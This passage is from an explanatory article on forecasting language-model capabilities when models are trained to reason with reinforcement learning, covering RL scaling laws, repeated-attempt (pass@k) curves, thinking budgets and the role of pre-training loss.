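| Sigmoid across developers | Published sizes, training data and scores | 10 times the compute | 6 points for averages; more for some single tasks |
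| Compute and prompt length | Scores with prompts of different lengths | 13 times the compute | 0.2 to 6.9 points on pooled mathematics |

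## Do forecasts still work when models are trained to reason at length?

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised one model's score on AIME 2024, the American contest with whole-number answers, from 15.6% to 77.9% without making the model larger or training it on more general text. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training at 100,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. That was 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learned to predict text.

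A scaling law based on parameters, tokens and pre-training compute would predict the same score before and after a model is trained to reason at length. On the invented accuracy curve used earlier, raising the score from 15.6% to 77.9% takes about 30 times as much pre-training compute, or nearly two and a half years of growth if compute quadruples each year.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. This increased its inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering. A forecaster now has to consider the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering.

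### Training on answers a computer can check

DeepSeek's method needs problems with known answers, but no worked solutions:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often 16.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
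4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the solutions with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all 16 are right, they all score the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The most useful problems are those the model sometimes solves.

DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, so the company built a more readable version, R1, from the same base model. The first stage of training, fine-tuning on a few thousand example solutions, produced a model that scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and further training brought the final model to 79.8%. Models with the same pre-training therefore scored from 15.6% to 79.8%, depending on the training that followed.

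OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o (9.3% in the appendix). On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o 60.3%. Two graphs with compute on a logarithmic scale show o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly, one with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other with the compute used for answering. The graphs suggest that each kind of compute might have its own scaling law, but OpenAI did not publish a formula.

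### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues proposed a formula for the share of attempts that succeed, R, after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start of training. A is the ceiling, the rate that training would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 20% of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

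The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the very beginning, and extended it to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve. Scores for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

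These forecasts succeeded, but they cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024 also improved steadily, though the researchers did not fit their main curves to them.

The ceiling depended on the details of training. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three identical runs suggested an uncertainty of about two points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A forecaster who looks only at the latest score in a short experiment can therefore choose the worse method. Fitting the whole curve can show that the slower method will eventually overtake the other.

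A ceiling also makes a forecast much more pessimistic. If the ceiling A is 61%, no amount of compute will bring the model to 80%. But the ceiling applies only to one model trained in one way, and a change as small as the more precise arithmetic can move it. Treating it as permanent would repeat the mistake of those who read the 10^35 estimate for MATH as a prediction about all future methods.

Some researchers use a simpler law without a ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same number of points. This law and the sigmoid are hard to tell apart in the middle of the curve, but their predictions differ at higher compute. When B is 2, a straight line through the points at half and twice C_mid would predict 110% of the possible gain at four times C_mid, while the sigmoid predicts 94%.

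Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws on a 14-billion-parameter model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted each law to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the model had used nearly twice as much compute. The straight line predicted later scores better when the model trained only on mathematics, but when the training included some programming problems, progress slowed and the sigmoid did better. Both laws worked well for mathematics tests but were less reliable for programming and planning, so a forecaster can't assume that a curve fitted to one subject will hold for another.

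Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, included model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters. Errors fall faster when k(N) is larger. k(N) grows with model size but can't exceed K, and it reaches half of K when the model has N₀ parameters. The equation, fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. That model is only 2.25 times as large as the largest one in the fit, and the benefit of size was already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. The same form of equation fitted Llama 3 models.

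As in pre-training, the choice of score affects how well a curve extrapolates. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) could predict players' relative rankings in two computer games at up to 100 times the compute, but not their average scores.

To predict a date from any of these laws, a forecaster also needs the growth rate of reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report that it rose more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Such increases are affordable while reinforcement learning is a small part of the training budget. For R1-Zero, a 27-fold increase would have made reinforcement learning cost as much as pre-training. Beyond that point, spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the total budget, so a forecast that extends the early growth rate for several years will probably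 be too optimistic.

### Many attempts at the same problem

A developer can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. But the success rate averaged over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, −ln(average success rate) ≈ a / k^b, where a and b are constants.

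A test with just two problems shows why the average behaves differently. Suppose a model solves the easy problem on half of its attempts and the hard one on one attempt in a thousand:

| Attempts at each problem | Easy problem solved | Hard problem solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

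Within ten attempts, the model almost always solves the easy problem. Another 90 attempts raise the average by only about four points, because nearly all the remaining failures are on the hard problem. A forecaster who saw only the first three rows might think the model had levelled off just above 50%.

Two problems produce a curve with a step, but a real test has problems of many difficulties, and their steps blend together. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law if the distribution of the problems' success rates also follows one near zero. If the exponent b of the average's power law is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the share of problems that remain unsolved, once that share is small.

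This suggests a better way to forecast than extending the average. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how success rates are distributed across the problems, including rates too low to measure directly, and then use that distribution to calculate the result of more attempts. On simulated data with a known answer, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit. The ordinary fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

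A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. When a computer can check every step, as with the machine-checked proofs of open problems, one success in 10,000 attempts is enough. For a word problem, the developer has to rely on a verifier or a majority vote, which may choose a wrong answer.

### New skills, or more dependable ones?

Researchers can also use repeated attempts to study what reinforcement learning changes. If it teaches new skills, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

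In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

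Lucky guesses complicate this comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six that they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. So the base model could sometimes solve very hard problems, but the difference between the models is too small to mean much.

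Later studies found cases of both kinds. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues usually saw the same pattern as Yue's team. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2. About 13% of its solutions followed a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used it.

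Researchers continued to disagree through 2026 about whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes that it mainly helps models finish their answers and solve problems reliably, and rarely lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practising simple steps lets a model build long solutions that the base model could not. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a project whose researchers found that much longer training let models solve some problems that were previously out of reach.

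Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%. On a derivation with 100 independent steps, its chance of success rises from 0.003% to 37%. In theory, the base model could already solve the problem, but it would need nearly 38,000 attempts on average to succeed once. For someone who needs the derivation, the trained model therefore has a new skill.

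Yue's result is useful for forecasting even if it isn't universal. A base model's success rate over many attempts indicates how much reinforcement learning could gain by making rare successes common. Yue and colleagues used the base model's success rate over 256 attempts as an approximate upper limit, and all six training methods they compared remained well below it. Steinhardt reasoned similarly in 2022, using Minerva's successes among 256 attempts to judge how much it might gain from better selection of answers. This approach fails for problems that the base model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that such problems give ordinary reinforcement learning no successful attempt to learn from.

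### Stating the thinking budget

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2023 that a model would score at least 80% on AIME 2024 by the end of 2024. Whether o1 fulfilled the prediction depends on how it was allowed to answer:

| Model | How it answered | Score | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | One attempt per problem | 74% | No |
| o1 | Majority vote among 64 attempts | 83% | Yes |
| o1 | Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a trained scoring program | 93% | Yes |
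| R1-Zero | One attempt per problem | 77.9% | No |
| R1-Zero | Majority vote among 16 attempts | 86.7% | Yes |
| R1 | One attempt per problem | 79.8% | No |

o1 has the same parameters in all three rows. Reaching 93% took about 1,000 times as much computation to write solutions as reaching 74%, and also required a separate program to choose among the solutions. The contest has only 15 problems, so the two scores differ by about three problems.

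The length of a single attempt matters just as much. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 passed the 95% standard for long multiplication at its maximum reasoning setting but fell far short at its minimum, where it used about 1/400 as many tokens. A forecast that GPT-5 will multiply reliably therefore can't be scored unless it specifies how much reasoning the model is allowed.

A testable forecast has to state the maximum number of tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the method of choosing an answer, and whether the model may run code. Keeping these conditions the same across models also makes trends easier to interpret. If developers give each new model more computation than the last and publish its best score, the scores will rise even if the models are no better at using a given amount of computation.

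Forecasters can also predict how much compute a model will need to reach a threshold score, instead of when a model will reach it. A later model may need only one attempt to reach a score that takes 1,000 attempts today, so today's result gives some warning of the later one. R1-Zero already scored higher than o1 when each had one attempt, although neither reached 80%.

### Does the base model still matter?

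Forecasting a base model's loss from compute would still be useful if that loss predicted the model's score after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly with chess, because small models can learn it and a computer can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning.

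Among models with the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as reinforcement-learning compute increased. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here f(L) is the score predicted from the pre-training loss L at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref. The slope, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. It depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pre-training tokens T. According to this law, the best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning rises as total compute increases, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

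The chess experiments also fit the mixed evidence on new skills. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. They applied reinforcement learning to copies saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens. The copies with lower loss again reached higher scores, and those with more pre-training improved faster. All the copies came from one training run, so loss fell as the number of tokens grew, and the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens. It also doesn't show that the same law holds for models hundreds of times larger.

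Experiments from 2025 also showed that the base model matters. Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of that model's reinforcement-learning compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher. But these comparisons used the same reinforcement-learning method throughout, whereas developers keep changing theirs.

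To measure the effect of those changes, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after any further training. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. The limit stayed nearly the same on four of six tests, including two of expert knowledge, but kept rising on the hardest problems in MATH.

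For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on hard competition problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Pre-training therefore still helps to predict which of two models will be better at mathematics if their developers train them to reason in the same way. But a forecaster who used the early 13-billion-parameter models to set a minimum size for solving the competition problems would have been wrong within four years.
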